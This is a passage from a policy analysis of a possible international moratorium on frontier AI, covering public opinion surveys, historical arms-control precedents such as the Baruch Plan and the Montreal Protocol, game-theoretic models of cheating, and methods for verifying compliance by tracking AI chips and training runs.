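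None of the surveys described here tested how Americans would respond to a rival that kept its side of an agreement. The closest is an experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, which tested how to tell Americans about the dangers of an arms race with China. The experiment found that communicating these dangers requires explaining the policy trade-offs, which fits the polls above.

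### Opinion in China and elsewhere

The Public First poll also covered Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France, but not China. In all six countries, 45% to 51% of people supported a pause and 31% to 40% wanted development to continue.

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical regulations whose features varied at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices. Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation that put safety ahead of innovation. The preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large.

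Respondents in five of the countries preferred international rules, but those in the United States had no clear preference and those in China preferred national rules. A moratorium depends most on the agreement of these two countries. The Chinese preference for safety over innovation was also too small to be statistically significant (*p* = 0.072). However, the regulations in the study concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Someone who wants their own government to write the rules for workplace AI might still support a treaty on superintelligence.

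Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the two countries about who should be trusted to govern AI. People in both trusted their own government most and the rival government least. Chinese respondents may be reluctant to criticise their government in a survey, so the finding that they trust it most is less certain than the finding that they trust the rival government least.

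Other evidence suggests that Chinese people are more enthusiastic about AI than Americans. *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (Semafor, 2025) reports an Edelman survey in which 54% of people in China embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17% in the United States. In *Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024), 80% of 1,028 students at China's two leading universities expected AI to do more good than harm. Some of these students may later advise the government, but surveying them is not a substitute for surveying the experts who advise it now. People can also be enthusiastic about today's AI products and still fear losing control of much more powerful systems.

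Fear of AI does not always make people want restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, and found that respondents who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, contrary to what the researchers had expected. One possible reason is that people who think a technology is dangerous do not want their enemies to be the only ones who have it.

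### What officials and executives believe

Researchers have surveyed American local officials about AI, but these officials would not take part in negotiations with China. The evidence on national leaders consists mostly of speeches, interviews and a few exercises, such as ones in which European officials played cabinet members. All of these can mislead, since a leader who says in public that a rival can't be trusted may be saying so as a bargaining tactic.

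*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a discussion at the 2026 World Economic Forum in which the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. If they meant it, they were describing a trust dilemma. The paper also proposes surveying American and Chinese experts about which risks they fear and what would be enough to address them. It predicts many contradictory answers, but also perhaps some unexpected agreement between the two countries. Such a survey would be more useful to negotiators than another poll of the general public.

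### Does rising concern make a moratorium more likely?

Roussel and colleagues argue that states act on the danger they perceive and that the perceived danger is rising. The polls they cite cannot establish a rise because, apart from the Future of Life Institute's, they date from 2023 and used different questions. In one, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. In another, about 60% supported a six-month pause. Measuring a trend requires asking similar samples the same question over several years. AI Impacts has done this, and its results suggest a modest increase in concern among researchers between 2023 and 2024. In October 2026, a Cybernews survey reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* found that nearly 40% of researchers wanted to slow the most advanced AI. The survey had only 103 respondents and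 a margin of error of more than nine points, so its result is consistent with no change from AI Impacts' 34%.

Even a clear increase in perceived risk would have a mixed effect in the model. In their example of two equal states, with a cost of losing control (*C*) of 2, raising the perceived risk of racing from 5% to 15% makes a mutual pause stable, as their argument predicts. But each state will then pause only if it thinks the chance of its rival pausing is above about 79%. Li's results suggest that neither public is nearly that confident in the other government.

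Much less trust would be enough if concern also raised *C*. At a *C* of 5, the threshold falls to about 20%. But the surveys above mostly measure how likely respondents think a disaster is or how worried they are, and none measures how bad they think losing control would be compared with losing to a rival. Strategists most need that comparison, ideally from the people who would make the decision.

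Public concern also has to reach those people and change what they do. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that this may not happen, but cite the safety institutes and summits that followed the 2023 warnings as signs that it has. Those steps were inexpensive and did not require any country to give up its place in the AI race. In September 2026, when 48% of Americans favoured a pause, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning the development of superintelligence. According to The Blaze, Trump rejected the idea because he thought America should lead the race.

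## Historical cases of rivalry and restraint

Historical cases show how leaders behaved when they faced a real rival and real stakes, which surveys and exercises cannot do. Researchers usually work in three steps:

1. They choose an earlier technology that gave rivals similar incentives, such as a large advantage for whoever was ahead and a danger that all of them shared.
2. They trace why attempts to control it succeeded or failed.
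3. They ask which of the conditions behind that outcome also hold for AI.

Zwetsloot's *Syllabus* (2018), a reading list on AI and international security, includes biotechnology, cyber weapons and general-purpose technologies among possible comparisons with AI, but most of the work is about nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe chose the nuclear case for *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) because leaders took the danger seriously from the start and openly debated international control while a race was beginning.

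### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed a plan under which it would eventually give them up. A State Department committee had finished the first version in March, with help from consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They assumed that inspections alone would not be enough, so a United Nations authority would own all uranium and plutonium, from the mines onwards, and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. It would spread the plants across several countries so no country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, this version relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

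The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the UN's atomic energy commission on 14 June 1946, describing the task in his opening as "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no Security Council veto on atomic matters. The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two advantages in bargaining, the secrecy of its research and the secrecy of its uranium supplies, and that it would have to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

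Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would destroy all atomic bombs within three months and punish violators under their own laws, and the veto would remain. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

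Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Any sequence of steps would have exposed one side before the other. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like preparation for an attack. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have been enough, because these obstacles would have remained.

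They also list ways the comparison with AI fails. In the 1940s governments controlled and paid for nuclear technology, whose commercial value was still unclear. Private companies develop most AI and already sell it worldwide, so an international authority would have to take over or restrict working businesses. Even in 1946, Baruch returned mining and refining to private industry.

### Races against an imagined rival

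Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2022 that policymakers should be wary of claims about new arms races because the United States had twice raced against an opponent that was far behind.

Fear of a German atomic bomb helped drive the American bomb project during the Second World War. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. German officials decided against a full-scale bomb programme in 1942, but the Allies did not know this. In November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were years behind. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project soon afterwards because he had joined it only to deter Germany. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States tested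 its bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

A missile race followed Khrushchev's boasts, when Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, but by late 1961 satellite photographs had helped to disprove it. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967, and the Soviet Union built up its own force.

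The usual lesson from these cases is to check whether a rival is racing before joining in. They also suggest that learning the rival is not racing may not stop a race once it has started. By late 1944 Japan was another possible target for the bomb, and by 1961 the missile programme had contractors and military commanders who wanted it to continue.

But a wrong estimate can still be reasonable. In 1939 Germany had some of the world's best nuclear physicists, and even a small chance of a German bomb might have justified the American project. Governments also underestimate their rivals. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, thought that Soviet industry and uranium were too poor to produce a bomb quickly. Two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which is about how long the Soviet Union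 took after Hiroshima. If fewer officials had shared Groves's view, more might have seen a reason to bargain.

Estimating a rival's progress in AI is easier in one respect, because anyone can test a released model. Models kept for internal use are harder to judge, and estimates go out of date much faster. The missile gap lasted about four years. If a mistake about AI took that long to correct, several generations of models would appear in the meantime.

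### How inspection became acceptable

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined how the United States and the Soviet Union came to inspect each other's missiles. The SALT I agreements of 1972 limited long-range missiles and missile defences, but the Soviet Union refused inspections because it feared espionage, and the two sides checked compliance mainly by satellite.

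The Soviet position changed under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the 1991 START treaty cut long-range weapons. Both allowed extensive inspections:

- Each country told the other where its missiles were and when it destroyed any.
- Inspectors visited these declared sites under annual quotas, which ranged from 10 to 28 visits across the two treaties and their successor, New START. They mostly counted and measured.
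- Teams of 30 lived beside a few missile factories and checked everything leaving them that was large enough to hold a banned missile.
- Hosts escorted inspectors and checked their equipment, to limit spying.

Inspectors did not search for secret sites, which remained a job for satellites and intelligence agencies.

Baker's main lesson is to start with a limited system that governments can expand later. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, where more was at stake. The International Atomic Energy Agency likewise began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's declared nuclear facilities. It gained stronger powers to look for undeclared facilities after Iraq had nearly built a bomb in secret in the early 1990s.

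Gorbachev's change of policy, 15 years after SALT I, could explain both INF and START, so the order of events does not show that the early verification systems made the later ones possible. American policy also shifted. When Soviet negotiators accepted intrusive inspections in 1987, the United States backed away from its demand to inspect any site at any time, because it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive facilities.

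Baker reports that the strongest inspection systems had no known major failures and detected the few serious violations known to have been attempted. This is encouraging but weak statistical evidence, because a system that caught only 37% of attempts would still have a 5% chance of catching three in a row, and the record excludes any violations that were never discovered.

Good inspections also depend on continued political support. Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty could run only until February 2026.

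Unlike a missile, a trained AI model can be copied in minutes and hidden on a few disks. Baker therefore limits the comparison to training on thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check, but no comparable method can reveal that an AI system will cause harm. Governments could therefore agree on how many chips a rival had and still disagree about whether its AI was safe.

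The United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, so neither side could tell from a distance what such a spacecraft was for. Close inspection would have exposed technology that both armed forces and private companies relied on. Missiles in silos, by contrast, looked different from civilian rockets and had a single purpose. The same governments reached agreement on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons, so politics alone probably doesn't explain the difference. AI is more like the spacecraft, because military and commercial systems can run the same model on the same chips.

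### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction, but it gave nobody the power to inspect.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built a secret weapons programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisation Biopreparat operated from 1973 to 1991, employed more than 50,000 people and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox. Some of the biological agents were ready for delivery by intercontinental missile. The West learned how large the programme was only after two scientists from the programme defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

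Wasil and colleagues conclude that an agreement on AI would need strong verification. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Alibek later wrote that he and his Soviet colleagues did not believe it. Inspections would therefore have helped the complying country too. In a trust dilemma, a country may break an agreement because its rival is complying but cannot prove it.

Governments then spent years negotiating a system of checks, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Its negotiator complained that a country could hide weapons work in facilities it did not have to declare, and that inspections would endanger companies' secrets. Meeting either complaint would have made the other worse, because the same laboratory can produce a vaccine or a weapon. Inspectors would have had to look closely to tell the difference, which would have revealed commercial research.

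AI has a similar problem, but governments would lose far more by giving up AI than by giving up biological weapons. The United States abandoned its biological weapons before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, partly because it already had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs. Few governments think of advanced AI that way. However, large-scale training needs big data centres that use a lot of electricity, and these are harder to disguise than a germ laboratory.

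### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1987, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

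Members of the Montreal Protocol could not import CFCs from nonmembers, and later could not export to them either. Staying out therefore meant losing customers and suppliers, much as it would in Nordhaus's climate club. Developing countries had ten extra years to make the cuts, but China and India still held back because replacing CFCs would be expensive. In 1990 members created a fund to cover such costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every country in the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

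Strategists conclude from this that penalties work best alongside payments. Wasil and colleagues find that the IAEA and the international body that enforces the chemical weapons ban also use benefits in this way. The IAEA helps members with nuclear energy, and the chemical weapons body supports peaceful chemistry. But the case of China and India cannot show how much each measure contributed, because the two countries faced the trade restrictions and were offered money at about the same time.

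The protocol was also unusually easy to accept for the United States, which did most to promote it. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion but bring Americans about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mainly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country acted. Among the games described earlier, this was harmony, in which restraint is the better choice whatever others do.

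Companies also had less to lose from limits on CFCs than AI companies would from limits on frontier AI. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supported international limits from 1986 and could expect to sell the substitutes. A company that stopped developing frontier AI would have no equally valuable product to sell instead. Scientists can also detect CFC violations by measuring the atmosphere, which they can't do for secret AI training. In 2018 they reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one banned CFC and later traced much of it to eastern China.

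### Do arms races lead to war?

The political scientist Michael Wallace reported in 1979 that serious disputes between major powers were about 20 times as likely to become wars if an arms race had come first. Paul Diehl re-examined the question in 1983 and found a much weaker relationship.

| Study | Disputes that became wars after an arms race | Disputes that became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
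| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |

Diehl's difference is small enough that one at least as large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

Much of the disagreement is about how to count cases. Wallace counted each pair of opponents in the two world wars separately, so a few wars became many cases. Diehl combined these pairs and also defined an arms race differently. Susan Sample later found that military build-ups on both sides made escalation more likely before the Second World War, but not clearly afterwards, when nuclear weapons may have made leaders more cautious.

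Better counting would not show whether arms races cause wars. Countries arm because they expect to fight, so the same hostility may cause both the arms race and the war. Both studies also start from disputes, so they leave out any arms race that deterred one. Charles Glaser, another political scientist, argues that some build-ups are a sensible response to danger while others waste money and make war more likely. If so, the average effect of all arms races is little help in judging a particular one. An AI race could also end in a disastrous accident without a war, and none of these studies would count that.

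### Problems with arguing from analogy

People draw different lessons from the failure of the Baruch Plan in 1946. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* offered it as guidance for the SALT II negotiations. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, cites the failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty, even when doing so would be best for humanity. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that targeted enforcement may be more practical than giving one body a monopoly on a dangerous technology. The failure is consistent with all three readings, so it cannot show which is right.

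Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the episode is a single observation and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They therefore study how officials formed beliefs and made decisions, instead of relying on the outcome. This provides more evidence, but mainly about the United States, because historians know much less about Soviet decisions.

Wasil and colleagues compared five agreements, looking at each one's purpose and powers, how its members govern it, and how one of them broke or undermined it.

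| Agreement | Inspections | Problem | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Yes | Iran's secret nuclear programme | An Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002 |
| START treaties | Yes | Russia stopped inspections | Russia refused openly |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Syria kept using chemical weapons | International investigations |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports | No | Russia blocked updates to the lists of controlled goods | Russia did so openly, at meetings |
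| Biological Weapons Convention | No | The Soviet weapons programme | Defectors revealed it |

The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems that verification made the difference. All five agreements had serious problems, including the three with inspections, and outsiders exposed Iran's secret programme just as defectors exposed the Soviet one. Inspections helped after the exposure, when IAEA inspectors could confirm the accusation against Iran, which led to UN sanctions and eventually to the 2015 nuclear deal. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors who could confirm the accusation against the Soviet Union.

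Researchers can also pick cases to suit a conclusion. Someone who favours a treaty on AI can cite the Montreal Protocol, and an opponent can cite Biopreparat. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended studying both successful regulation and harmful regulation, such as the attempts to restrict exports of encryption software. A stricter approach would be to list every technology that meets a fixed rule, such as every weapon that rival powers considered limiting, before looking at the outcomes. Pairs like missiles and anti-satellite weapons, where the same governments limited one but not the other, would then be especially useful.

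Even a list of negotiations would leave out technologies that governments dropped without negotiating. Suppose rivals considered 30 dangerous technologies, raced to build 10 and abandoned the other 20. A historian who studied only the 10 races would conclude that rivals never show restraint, although they did in 20 of the 30 cases.

Abandoned projects can be poor guides to AI, however, because many had little value. In 1964 the United States cancelled Project Pluto, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, when ordinary long-range missiles could already do the job. Another country may also take up an abandoned technology later, as Russia did when it announced its own nuclear-powered cruise missile in 2018. Sweden is a more relevant case because it gave up work on an atomic bomb in the 1960s, although the bomb was clearly valuable and Sweden had the skills to build one. But Sweden was not competing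 for world leadership. An ideal precedent for AI would be a leading power that gave up a decisive technology while its main rival could still build it, and none of the cases above fits.

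## Whether an agreement could be verified

A leading power would find it easier to give up a decisive technology if it could see that its rival had too. Verification can change the payoffs enough that the two are no longer in the prisoner's dilemma described at the start. In that game, a fast developer gets 4 against a careful rival because the rival finds out too late to respond. If the rival finds out early and speeds up as well, the fast developer gets closer to 2, which is worse than the 3 from mutual restraint.

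### How soon cheating must come to light

Suppose both sides have paused, and a side that cheats unnoticed for *L* months gains a lead of *L* months, which is enough to win. If its rival notices and restarts after *d* months, the lead is only *d* months. Suppose also that payoffs change in proportion to the lead:

- The cheater gets 2 + 2*d*/*L*, which rises from 2 with no lead to 4 with a full one.
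- The side that complied gets 2 − *d*/*L*, which falls from 2 to 1.

Mutual compliance has a payoff of 3, so the gain from cheating is 2*d*/*L* − 1. Complying is at least as good as cheating when *d* is at most half of *L*. The table shows the results when *L* is 12.

| Delay (months) | Payoff for cheating | Gain over complying | Trust needed to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.17 | −0.83 | 9% |
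| 3 | 2.50 | −0.50 | 33% |
| 5 | 2.83 | −0.17 | 71% |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0 | 100% |
| 9 | 3.50 | 0.50 | No amount is enough |

The last column is the minimum probability a side must give to its rival complying for complying to be its own better choice. Fast detection lowers this number because it limits the damage to a side that trusted a cheater. The delay includes the time needed to respond, so if the complying side needs two months to restart, a six-month delay means it detected the cheating within four.

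Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that *L* shrinks during a pause. In the main example, a country six months behind secretly resumes work while the leader stays paused. If it resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. Because both countries keep adding chips, that time falls to 8.6 months if it resumes after one year and 5.7 months after two, although the visible gap between them has not changed.

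In Gan's model, monitoring has only some chance of catching a cheater in time. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5, successful cheating 3.2 and a race 1, so a 32% chance is just enough to deter cheating (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5). As the time available shrinks, keeping the chance at 32% takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. This happens 18.9 months into a planned 36-month pause, or after 10.9 months if a response takes two months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to 31.8 months, and a verified promise by the follower to match the leader's safety research delays it to 25.5. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost.

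Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. With a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheats anyway would escape detection 68% of the time, and few defence ministries would accept those odds. Detection also deters cheating only if the other side would respond. In a version where racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused than race, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating for the first six months. After that, safety research has lowered the risk enough to make the leader's threat to race believable.

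### What an agreement limits and what inspectors can see

An agreement might limit four things, and some are much easier to observe than others:

- **Computing power.** Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.
- **Training runs.** A chip looks the same whatever it is running, so inspectors need records or measurements of its activity.
- **Capabilities.** Inspectors have to test a model, and to know that the developer has not kept a better one back.
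- **Internal deployment.** A developer can use a model privately, for example to speed up its own research, and tests of its public products would not reveal this.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions. Have developers described their computing accurately? Does the work they describe follow the rules? Are their known data centres doing any work they haven't described? Do they have unknown data centres? A cheater will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations of three kinds but only 20% of the fourth kind, they should expect to catch about 20% of determined cheaters.

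Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions.

| Layer | Readiness | What it could expose | When it could be in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Early versions on sale, probably hackable | The chip's code and data, though confidentiality features could limit what inspectors see | Last, perhaps after replacing millions of chips |
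| Taps on the network between chips | Proposed | Data passing between chips, unless it is encrypted and inspectors lack the key | After makers design, build and install the devices |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-runs of declared work | Proposed, with unsolved problems | Power use, and models and data during re-runs | After makers build the sensors and secure computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Used in other fields | What staff know | At short notice |
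| Interviews with staff | Used in other fields | What staff know | At short notice |
| National intelligence | In use | Whatever agencies can obtain | Now |

They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that cheaters could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The six layers may also provide less protection than six independent ones would. Three independent layers that each catch half of all cheaters would together catch 88%, but the three layers that depend on people are not fully independent, because a small and loyal team could defeat all three.

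In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify it. They studied five families of possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. They still found workable approaches, but concluded that detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons face severe political challenges.

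### Counting and locating chips

Inspectors can check what AI chips are doing if they know where every chip is. Tracking new chips looks achievable because so few companies make the essential parts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Governments could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and halt production at any factory they could not monitor.

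Chips already sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI estimates there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced the owners of 15.7 million, but has located the data centres of only about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a September 2026 paper, describes a way to check a chip's declared location by measuring how quickly it answers a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometres from the server. Export officials do not yet use this method, but the paper describes it as possible with existing technology and not invasive, since it reveals only the chip's location. The method cannot locate a chip that never answers. Auditing how much computing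 cloud companies provide to each customer would reveal more but is more invasive, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that organisations with their own chips do not go through a cloud company.

Export controls could be a useful trial for these methods, as the September paper suggests, but they are an easier case than a treaty. Under export controls, a buyer accepts checks to get American chips. A treaty between the United States and China would also require American companies to accept checks on China's behalf.

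Governments can start looking for undeclared data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report one of the few measured results, from a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in such images. The program found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed all four smaller sites. The sample was small, and the detection rates do not measure how often the program would mistake an ordinary building for a data centre. They also apply only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might be able to hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

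Whether satellite detection is good enough depends on the training limit in the agreement. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would take more than three years to perform 10²⁷ operations, the limit in two of the plans Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The same chips would reach the 10²⁴ limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in just over a day, and 1,000 chips would reach it in 12 days. Real training takes longer because chips rarely run at full speed, but satellites would still do little to enforce the lower limit, though they could help enforce the higher one. The lower limit is therefore safer only if other methods can find small sites.

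### Inspecting chips and checking records

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early and detailed design for checking training runs. The title refers to a language model. The design, which nobody had built or tested as a whole, works as follows:

1. At random moments, each chip saves a copy of the part of the model it is training. It also stores a short code called a hash, which identifies that copy but does not reveal its contents.
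2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the codes. The developer has to match each code to a training record.
4. Secure computers repeat parts of the training to check that the record is genuine, then check whether the run followed the rules.

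Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. Suppose a run used 1% of a company's chips, and each of them had a 95% chance of saving a copy during the inspection period. A randomly chosen chip then has a 0.95% chance of holding evidence. The chance of finding no evidence in *s* checks is 0.9905 to the power *s*, which falls to 10% after about 240 checks. The number of checks needed is nearly the same whether the company owns 100,000 chips or a million.

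Shavit calculated that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, would have a 90% chance of detecting a training run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Thirty days is well within the six months in the example above, but the time that matters is counted from the start of the run, which can last for months. Inspectors can check chips during a run, but catching it early means detecting less training, which takes more checks. The number of checks needed is inversely proportional to the size of the run, so a limit of 10²⁴ operations would take about 2,300 inspectors.

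The calculation assumes that the rest of the design works. Repeating a training run does not give exactly the same result, so inspectors need a test that tolerates small differences without accepting a forged record. Shavit also had no reliable way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt until researchers found a way to do so. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features.

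### Protecting secrets

Thorough checks of AI training could expose a company's models, data and methods, and a government's military work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published Harack and colleagues' report, says that ideally a country could prove it follows the rules without compromising either side's most important secrets.

One proposal from Baker and colleagues is a small computing centre that both sides guard. The inspecting side supplies and secures the machines, so it can trust the results. The inspected side controls everything that leaves the building, and might let out only a "pass" or "fail" for each test. This would greatly reduce the risk of leaks, but the inspected side would still have to trust that its guards had blocked every other way for information to get out.

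Gan's model includes only the money and effort that monitoring takes. If governments also fear that monitoring would expose their secrets, they have more reason to avoid it, and an agreement would end sooner than the model predicts or never start.

### Monitoring built into hardware

Security features inside AI chips could produce a signed record of everything a chip does, so inspectors would not have to infer its activity from outside. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have released or announced chips with some of these features. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted such technology in confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But both parties cooperated in those tests, and treaty verification has to work even when the government that controls the chips wants to deceive the inspectors.

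Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could do this. In 2024, by Intel's count, researchers found 55 weaknesses in related security technology from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers often cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can design them for security and add them to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips. The design is schematic and does not address undeclared data centres. Taps that record everything passing between individual chips would provide more information, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware around the chips.

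Power meters are simpler. If a data centre uses enough power for 10,000 busy chips and its declared work needs 8,000, inspectors can ask what the other 2,000 are doing. But the method is imprecise. A 5% error at a site with 100,000 chips is equivalent to 5,000 chips.

Any monitoring device could also be a tool for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides approve one simple, public design, take apart a random sample of the devices, and limit what the rest can transmit. They acknowledge that this would be difficult.

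### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. If only 20 people knew about the violation, the chance would be 18%.

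Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. Inspectors could limit their questions to agreed subjects, so that staff could report a violation without revealing unrelated secrets. These programmes need no new technology, so they are the best place to start.

It is much less clear how long insiders would take to uncover a violation. Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons organisation, employed tens of thousands of people and had run for about 15 years when its first major defector reached the West. People in a secret project may be carefully chosen, closely watched and afraid. And as AI systems take over more research, fewer people will need to know about each project. Governments would be unwise to rely on insiders alone if they have only a few months to respond.

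### Smaller runs and better algorithms

A system that can detect today's large training runs may fail as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. If the computing needed fell by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 370 in three years, far fewer than satellites have been able to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden data centres is the part of verification most likely to fail first.

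Koopmanschap and Barten think the other parts would hold up better. Inspectors can still monitor chips in known data centres, or switch them off, even if a violation needs fewer of them. If governments also track every new chip, they have to find the hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts. This argument holds only if tracking is nearly complete, because even a small leak of new chips would matter more each year. They also do not explain how the United States and China would check each other's tracking.

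Baker and colleagues accept that nobody can keep a given level of capability out of reach forever. They think verification should cover the most advanced systems and give the world time to prepare defences before others can build the same thing. This is a reasonable aim for an agreement on pacing, but it offers much less to people who want a moratorium lasting decades.

Governments could gain more time by also limiting research into better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how inspectors might check such limits. It would help them that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance the most capable systems. But the paper predicts that AI will automate much of this research, which would make the number of human experts less important. Checking what scientists work on would also be more intrusive than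 counting chips.

### Hidden internal systems

A company or government may already have a powerful model when an agreement starts, or may train one secretly before inspectors arrive. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and copies are easy to hide, so Shavit's design does not include controls on models after training. Secret progress also matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms keep to a pacing agreement only if they can see each other's internal advances soon enough.

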